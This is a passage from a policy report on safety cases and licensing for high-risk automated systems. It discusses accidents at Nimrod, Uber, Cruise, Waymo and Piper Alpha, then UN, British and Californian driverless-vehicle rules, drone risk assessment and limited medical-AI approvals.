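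Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This was partly confirmation bias and partly a misuse of an operating record. The aircraft were ageing, the RAF had begun to use them more heavily, and they had had permanent refuelling equipment for only part of those 30 years. In November 2004, while the ministry's team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

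He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, came close to agreeing at the inquest. Army Technology reported that he said a hazard assessment containing mistakes could have identified the fault. That is plausible, since the duct was already on the list. But someone would also have had to pay for the repair or ground the aircraft, when the organisation supporting the fleet was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent.

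Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally, but did not count how many cases had each one. Many were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them, and auditors checked the procedure rather than the content. Few of the people who flew and maintained Nimrods at RAF Kinloss knew that the aircraft's safety case existed. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash.

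He still considered safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the regulator or the armed forces write them with help from the people who operate the aircraft. The operators might well have recognised the danger of fuel near a hot duct. But moving the work in-house would not have been enough, because the ministry's own team classified H73 as tolerable. A regulator that helps write a case is also less independent when judging it.

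### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

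Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The unit assumed that if the software failed, an attentive operator in the driver's seat would notice and take control in time.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

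Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. It therefore did not brake to reduce the force of the impact, and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. A rough calculation suggests that braking without the delay, at the system's normal limit, could have reduced the impact speed to around 25 miles an hour.

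The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to avoid her. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

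Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards that did not depend on this operator's attention:

- It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to test more cars.
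- It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had nevertheless caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it had good reason to doubt its main assumption.

The first two decisions and the braking delay had practical reasons, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection against a software error. A written dependability case might have made this obvious, since several branches of the argument would have rested on the same assumption about the operator.

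Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. By the zero-failure bound, driving that far without a fatal crash would have shown only that such crashes happened less than once in about 187,000 miles. Human drivers on city streets are involved in one about every 45 million miles. The record therefore could not justify removing safeguards, and the low failure rate may have made the operators less attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails.

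No outside authority had checked any of this. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing cars with someone inside. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or approve them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona have experts review each application before issuing a permit.

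Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, a system that alerted them if the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber also removed the braking delay. By the time of the NTSB report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour. Uber's simulation showed that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the woman. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind this crash, but it is weak evidence about any faults Uber had not found.

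In 2019 Uber also published the outline of a safety case for its self-driving cars, with an explicit argument in Goal Structuring Notation. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Uber never operated a driverless service under that safety case, so nobody can tell from Uber's record whether the argument was sound.

### What Cruise told its regulators

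On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. Cruise's software pulled over when this assumption was false. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

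The day after the crash, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some of those giving the briefings, according to Cruise's summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The presenters planned to play the full video and answer questions. In some meetings a poor internet connection kept the video from playing properly, and the presenters did not tell officials what the officials had probably missed (Michigan Public, 2024). The law firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. It did criticise the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024).

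The DMV's account, as summarized by the commentator Luu, was less favorable to Cruise. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended before the dragging and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise claimed to have shared the full video proactively. The filing also described simulations in which a Cruise car took the human driver's place and avoided the pedestrian, but these did not address the regulators' question, which was why a Cruise car had moved with a person underneath it.

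Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise, which commissioned the review, and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Anyone who relied only on the law firm's review would have had too favourable a picture of Cruise.

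The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. According to the Times of San Diego, the DMV's two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

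The DMV shared jurisdiction with the Public Utilities Commission, which had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service that August. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

An authority can withdraw a licence quickly only if it learns quickly that something is wrong. After this crash, Cruise held the recordings, chose how to present them and had a commercial reason to emphasise the human driver's fault. Requiring Cruise to report the crash would not have solved this, because it did report it. An authority could require a copy of the original recordings within a day, along with written answers to fixed questions, such as whether the car moved after hitting someone. The authority could then detect an incomplete answer more easily, and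 the company would have less excuse for giving one.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar violations that autumn, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

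Waymo reported no injuries from these violations, so they did not add to its injury crash counts and are compatible with its low crash rate. A car could pass stopped buses for years before a child stepped out at the wrong moment, and a safety argument based mainly on crashes would not reveal the danger until then. A normative oracle works well here because the legal rule is fairly precise and a tester can score each encounter with a bus whether or not anyone gets hurt.

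The violations after the update also show why a repair needs its own evidence. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that updated cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. It could stage some of these on a track, but would have to vary the buses, roads and lighting enough to represent real streets.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

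On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and gas leaked out and exploded. Pipelines from other platforms then burst in the heat and fed the fire.

The company had a system of written permits meant to prevent this. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that workers did not follow it properly and that managers had not noticed. Government inspectors who visited the platform shortly before the disaster also missed the problem. As with the Nimrod, the checks on a written procedure had failed.

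In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations followed in 1992. The operator of each installation had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had controlled them, and describe how people would survive a fire and escape. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had to accept the case before the installation could operate, although existing platforms had a transition period.

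The later record is encouraging. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell considerably, and British waters had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the three decades after it. Fatal accidents still happened on installations with safety cases. In 2003, two men died on Shell's Brent Bravo platform when gas escaped in one of its hollow legs. Counts of offshore deaths depend on whether they include helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people in 2009.

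It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases, because much else changed at about the same time. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators had to fit emergency valves to pipelines even before the safety-case rules took effect. New rules covered fire protection, evacuation and well design. Companies replaced or closed old platforms, and the memory of the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha probably made managers more careful whatever the law required.

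There is also no good record of leaks from before the change. The regulator began collecting detailed leak reports in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so the figures start at about the same time as the safety-case rules. They can show that leaks became less common while the rules were in force, but not whether the decline began before them.

The absence of another Piper Alpha is weaker evidence that the new rules work than it seems. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, and the new rules made no difference, there would still be a 30 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. Researchers could learn more by comparing Britain with Norway, whose platforms operate in the same sea but do not need a formally accepted safety case. But Norway also reformed its rules, and its fields and reporting practices differ, so the comparison would not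 be conclusive.

The changes companies made while preparing their safety cases could provide more direct evidence. If engineers moved a control room or added a fire wall because the analysis revealed a danger, the safety case probably helped, even if nobody can calculate how many lives it saved. Researchers would need to check the dates and reasons in company records, since a manager might credit the safety case with a change the company had already planned.

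### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids to patients at controlled rates, and a software fault can cause a fatal overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps between 2005 and 2009. In 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit an assurance case with each new pump, and it issued final guidance in 2014.

No published figures appear to show whether pumps with assurance cases harm fewer patients. Comparing the number of reports before and after 2010 would not settle the question, because hospitals may report more problems when a regulator draws attention to them, and the agency asked for other improvements at the same time. But hospitals keep pumps for many years, so models approved with and without assurance cases have been in use side by side. Researchers could compare their rates of serious faults per hour of use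 in the same hospitals, adjusting for the age of each pump. They would still have to separate the effect of the assurance case from that of a newer design.

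## Licensing driverless vehicles: the United Nations, Britain and California

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, no outside authority had examined the company's reasons for thinking the car was safe. The rules that the United Nations and California adopted in 2026 require developers to set out such reasons in a safety case. Britain is building its own licensing scheme under a 2024 Act. All three resemble evidence-based licensure, but they differ in what the developer must show and in how the authority can restrict its permission later.

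### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle standards, adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their content is largely the same. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the forum needed both because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. These countries include the European Union's members, Japan and South Korea, and an approval from one counts in the others. The global regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it is not binding in a country until that country writes it into national law.

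Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. The regulation covers cars, vans, buses and lorries, including vehicles in which a person must take over when asked. The manufacturer has to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

The authority first audits the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk from development until the vehicle leaves service. Such an audit would have found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department. The manufacturer then submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the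 manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. The draft even covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulators.

The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs' database of documents on vehicle rules, reproduces the record of that meeting.

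The draft global regulation contained some fixed rules of behaviour. The system must not cause collisions, must obey traffic law, and must stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The last rule would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian. Testers can use rules like these as normative oracles.

After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, cyber security incidents, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating limits. Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. It must also support remote termination, which switches off the driving system and keeps it off until someone restores authorisation. An authority can withdraw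 an approval if the vehicles no longer conform to it.

### Software that learns or cannot explain itself

The 2016 proposal for evidence-based licensure raised the problem of machines that keep learning after licensing. The UN rules avoid most of this problem. Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes the software will not learn inside the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. Evidence about one car should therefore still apply to others with the same software.

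A manufacturer can still collect data from its fleet, retrain the software at its own premises and send it out as an update. The authority then has to deal with a changed system, but the manufacturer chose to release it and could test it first.

End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive, are harder to fit into the rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a paper that Japan submitted in October 2026 warns that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may not find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed listing the issues first, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. A manufacturer can presumably apply for approval of an end-to-end system in the meantime, but its safety case will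 have to rely heavily on tests and operating records.

### When the UN rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the member countries on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It should therefore enter into force around 30 January 2027, except in countries that object or say they will not yet apply it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, which was too early for Regulation 185.

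The official guidance, which adds no obligations, will probably come out after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft that explained how to structure a safety case, how authorities can run confirmatory tests, and which events manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the guidance's possible adoption. For roughly a month or longer, authorities may have to judge safety cases without agreed guidance on what a good one contains.

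A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions cover things no requirement mentions. It raised the options of aligning the assessment chapter with the rest of the regulation, simplifying it or removing it. These gaps matter more than ordinary drafting errors because, under mutual recognition, other countries may inherit an oversight by the authority that grants an approval.

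China has moved fastest among the countries in the 1998 agreement. Its delegate said in January 2026 that the national rule would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). On 30 July China published a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Canada has not yet written a national standard. Transport Canada consulted until May 2026 on whether the global text suits Canadian law and driving conditions.

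### Britain: authorisation and pilot permits

Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement, but a UN approval would not be enough to let a car drive itself there. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary must also authorise the vehicle. To qualify, it must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably" to a statement of safety principles, which the Transport Secretary must write and lay before Parliament.

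Each authorisation states where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and names a company responsible for ensuring that it continues to meet the test. If the vehicle may travel with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee it. While an authorised feature is driving, a person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the vehicle drives.

The Transport Secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can fine a company or order it to fix a problem. Inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents, without assigning blame. A company commits a criminal offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. A company in Cruise's position would therefore have had a much stronger reason to mention the dragging.

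The government does not expect the full scheme to operate before the second half of 2027. It brought one part of the scheme, the permits for automated passenger services, forward to 2026 so that companies could pilot driverless taxis and buses. A permit can last up to five years and exempts the service from taxi and bus laws written for human drivers. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

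Such a permit is weaker evidence of safety than an authorisation. The Act allows permits for trials of vehicles that developers are still trying to make capable of driving themselves safely. In its code of practice for trials, the government recommends that developers write a safety case, but the code is guidance, not law. Pilots may supply operating evidence for later authorisations, much as limited licences were meant to in the 2016 proposal.

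The government consulted on draft safety principles until September 2026 and appears not to have published a final version by early October. Until it does, nobody can say precisely what a company must show to get a full authorisation.

### California: three permits and a safety case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. A developer needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the vehicles commercially. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The rules opened the scheme to heavy trucks, which the department had barred.

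Each testing stage requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which even a small fleet could cover in a few months. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days, and ten trucks driving 500 miles a day would cover 500,000 in 100 days. The developer must also submit a structured safety case, which matters more than the mileage.

California law sets no numerical level of safety. It requires the Department of Motor Vehicles to approve a deployment application if the developer's information and testing satisfy the department that the vehicles are safe on public roads. The developer specifies the operating limits and must ask the department before extending them.

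The most useful change in the new rules is that, after issuing a permit, the department can itself restrict the size of a fleet, where it operates, how fast it drives and in what weather. The department could already suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise, but an authority may hesitate to take such a drastic step over a moderate problem. Two months before that suspension, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

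Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of expected crashes, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. A ban on driving in heavy rain can remove the danger if rain causes it. The department therefore needs to know why the cars are failing before it can choose which driving conditions to ban. When it does not know, it can still usefully limit the number of cars.

Police can now also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. These notices give the department evidence of violations that harmed nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

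### No federal requirement for a safety case

As of October 2026, US federal law does not require a safety case for a driverless car. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment and crash protection. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them whatever software drives it. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can investigate a defect and seek a recall, but generally only once the vehicles are on the road.

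A vehicle that lacks equipment required by the standards needs an exemption, and the law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. NHTSA has asked for comments on interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles that companies want to deploy commercially. In January 2025 the agency also proposed a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety cases and safety management.

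NHTSA is revising its 2017 general guidance, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Possible chapters include safety cases and safety management systems. The new guidance will also be voluntary. The comment period runs until July 2027.

The global regulation could eventually change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a regulation once the forum has established it. A country that then decides it can't adopt the regulation need only explain why in writing. American support for the text in Geneva therefore does not mean the United States will require safety cases.

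### How the rules compare with evidence-based licensure

| Element | UN Regulation 185 | Britain, full scheme | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Can drive itself safely and legally | Safe to operate on public roads |
| Evidence and argument | Audit of safety management; safety case; simulation, track and road tests | Depends on safety principles and detailed rules not yet final | Safety case; minimum test miles |
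| Who decides | An approval authority in any participating country that issues approvals | The Transport Secretary | The Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Operating limits | Defined by the manufacturer and assessed for approval | Places and circumstances stated in the authorisation | Specified by the developer; the department can narrow them |
| Permission in stages | Not required | Pilot permits available before the full scheme starts | Three permits |
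| Changes after approval | No learning in the vehicle; controlled updates | The responsible company must keep the vehicle up to the standard | Wider operating limits need approval |
| Narrowing or withdrawal | Withdrawal of approval; remote termination | Variation, suspension or withdrawal | Limits on fleet, place, speed or weather; suspension or revocation |

California's staged permits come closest to the 2016 idea of a licence that expands as evidence accumulates, while the UN rules are more explicit about what the evidence must include. None of the three sets of rules, including Britain's, appears to state how confident the authority must be before granting approval.

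The UN rules also approve the driving system as part of a particular vehicle type. Britain has asked whether an authority could approve the system separately, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every car that uses it. Its paper lists difficulties similar to those of combining module licences: the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, either might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

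### The careful and competent driver

The British Act requires the safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads that are safer than they would be without such vehicles. Vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second if people used them instead of trains, because the extra road travel could cause more injuries overall.

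The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from criminal law. In Britain, a person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of such a driver. Courts apply this standard to one piece of driving after it has happened, but a licensing authority has to apply it in advance to millions of journeys, and it isn't obvious how.

Under one reading of the standard, a system passes if it injures fewer people than careful drivers would over the same journeys, even if it sometimes makes a mistake that no careful driver would make. The other reading compares behaviour in each situation, so a car that drives past stopped school buses fails however few crashes it has. In May 2026 Britain proposed wording for the UN guidance that would accept approaches based on either a reference driver or behaviour, as long as manufacturers explain how they apply the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS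 guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal. The wording accurately reflects the state of knowledge, but two cars could receive the same approval after meeting rather different standards.

Engineers have already quantified the reference driver's behaviour in a few situations. The guidance attached to UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, describes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

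If the other car is travelling 20 kilometres an hour slower, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before the reference driver starts to brake, and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap was more than about 10 metres, and a lane-keeping system should too. An inspector can test this on a track, but no comparable formula exists for judging whether a group of teenagers on a kerb is about to cross.

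### Pass marks or arguments

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to much of its content. In comments to the federal regulator, it complained that the standard of a competent and careful driver has no objective criteria, and that the text does not specify how much validation is enough (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). It wanted measurable requirements based on scenarios. It also argued that rules about a company's internal procedures depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, and that using a third party does not remove this subjectivity.

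This resembles the objection Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues made to safety cases in general. It has merit, because a company that must persuade an examiner cannot know in advance whether it will succeed.

But the Alliance does not always prefer firm criteria. It also objected to the rule that the system must not cause collisions, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. It objected to the rule that the system must obey traffic laws because these vary between states and often call for judgement. It asked the regulator to replace both rules with a requirement that there be no unreasonable risk. That standard is no easier to measure than "careful", though the collision rule may well be too strict.

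US federal safety standards have to be objective so that manufacturers can check for themselves whether they comply. A safety case is an argument that someone has to judge, and under self-certification nobody outside the company does so before the car goes on sale. Safety cases therefore fit European type approval or California's permits much better than they fit current federal law. If Congress wanted the federal regulator to rely on safety cases, it would probably also have to give the agency the power and staff to judge them.

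The AAMVA (2026), whose members run state motor vehicle departments, was happier with the draft and backed its focus on performance over prescription. One problem with pass marks for driverless cars is that the easiest things to measure may not be the ones that matter. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested simple measures on records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This means it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

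That is good enough to help a company decide where to look. It would work badly as a pass mark, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most of the alarms would be false. It would also miss dangers unrelated to following distance.

Choosing a threshold is hard even in the reporting rules. The draft counted an event as serious if someone needed medical attention or a vehicle needed towing. The Alliance pointed out that this could include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, or a car towed for a broken sensor with hardly a scratch. Raising the thresholds would reduce the paperwork but exclude some of the minor events that give early warning.

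The most sensible approach is probably to set minimum pass marks wherever engineers can defend the number, as they can for braking when another car cuts in. The safety case would then have to explain why passing those tests, together with the other evidence, is enough for the particular streets where the company wants to drive. This would give manufacturers some certainty and examiners some common ground, but the hardest judgements, about rare situations and unfamiliar failures, would still depend on the quality of the argument and of the people who review it.

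## Licensing drones and medical AI for limited uses

Regulators can keep a drone away from crowds, or restrict medical software to a list of drugs, far more easily than they can keep a driverless taxi away from pedestrians. Aviation and medical regulators already permit such narrow uses, and their experience shows which limits work.

### From a planned flight to an assurance level

European drone operators who want to fly beyond their own sight usually need an authorisation, and most apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes the method. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sorts operations into six assurance levels, from I (lowest risk) to VI (highest), and recommends safety objectives for each. Higher levels need better evidence.

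Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a light foam aircraft that is 2 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres a second. It will fly 100 metres above farmland with at most 40 residents per square kilometre. The classes below come from the current tables.

The company first describes the flight, including the airspace it will use and a buffer on the ground in case the aircraft comes down outside the planned area. It then looks up the ground risk class, which depends on the aircraft's size and speed and on the highest population density beneath it. The table reproduced in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* puts this aircraft in class 4. The company can subtract one class, leaving class 3, if the aircraft would not penetrate an ordinary house and will not fly over large outdoor crowds, since people indoors are then fairly safe.

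Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where the drone will almost never meet another aircraft, to *d*, which includes the airspace around busy airports. Low flight over countryside outside controlled airspace is class *b*, where the operator must be able to detect about half of the aircraft that come near and avoid them. An operator can sometimes lower the air risk class, for example by flying in reserved airspace.

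The company finds its assurance level in a table that crosses the two classes, as DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology* explains. It must also consider where the aircraft could go if it escaped the planned area, which in this case is anywhere within 5.4 kilometres, the distance it covers in three minutes. If a full stadium lies within that distance, the company needs stronger evidence that the aircraft cannot escape the planned area.

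Flying the same aircraft over a town changes the result considerably:

| | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Most residents per square kilometre | 40 | 3,000 |
| Ground risk class from the table | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk class after the reduction for shelter | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Tolerable rate of losing control | 1 in 100 flight hours | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
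| Hours without a loss of control needed to show this | 300 | 30,000 |

The last row applies the zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence. Losing control once every 100 hours would be intolerable for an airliner, but a light aircraft that comes down on farmland will probably hit nobody. A small company could fly 300 hours in a few months, but flying 30,000 would require a fleet.

### The evidence each level demands

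The safety objectives cover matters such as design, maintenance, crew training and bad weather. JARUS's *Annex E* (2024) grades each objective on integrity, which is how much safety the measure adds, and assurance, which is how the applicant shows this. At low assurance, the applicant declares that it has met the objective. At medium assurance it supplies evidence, and at high assurance a competent third party checks that evidence. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, this third party can be the authority itself or a body it names.

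Level II relies mostly on declarations. The drone retailer heliguy points out in *SAIL levels explained* that an authority can still refuse a level II application if the evidence is inadequate. At level IV, most objectives need medium or high assurance, and EASA verifies the drone's design.

SORA partly answers the objection that a regulator faces hundreds of safety cases with little in common. Its designers have already argued for the objectives that suit each level of risk, so applicants mainly supply evidence, and officials see the same objectives repeatedly. But SORA's two risk classes leave out some hazards, such as a battery fire in dry grass.

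### Flying beyond sight and machine learning in aviation

European rules allow low-risk drone flights without authorisation, but generally only if the pilot keeps the drone in sight. For a few standard types of flight beyond sight, the operator can submit a declaration instead of an application. One type allows flights up to 2 kilometres away, over ground the operator controls, if observers watch the airspace. In 2025, EASA added SORA 2.5, a method for assessing the risks of drone operations, to its official guidance.

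In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone must keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for drone flights below 400 feet that go beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, a delivery company could operate up to 100 drones with a permit, while a company with a larger fleet would need a certificate and a safety management system. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met standards the FAA had accepted. Like SORA, the proposal sets stricter conditions for flights over more people.

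Aviation regulators have been more cautious about machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that finished learning before it entered service from AI that continues to learn, and starts with the first kind. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for software that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later.

A drone with a trained vision system can still get a level II authorisation over farmland, because the authority relies more on the ground being empty than on the software. Limited licensing works well in this case, but the flights provide little evidence about whether the vision system would be safe over a town.

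### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A drone operator can apply again when its aircraft changes, but reapplying each time is slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its medical software regularly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

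The plan first lists specific changes. It then describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the results each version must achieve. It ends with an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined.

In an invented example, software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two makes of scanner. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a third make. The new version would have to find at least 92 per cent of strokes in scans it had never processed, with no loss of accuracy on the original scanners or in any age group. The manufacturer could not release a version that failed any of these tests. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new application.

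A manufacturer could weaken these tests by retraining until some version passed. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a limited permission for Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for it agrees. The office did so in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

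A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system compares the prescription with pharmacy records from the Surescripts network. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

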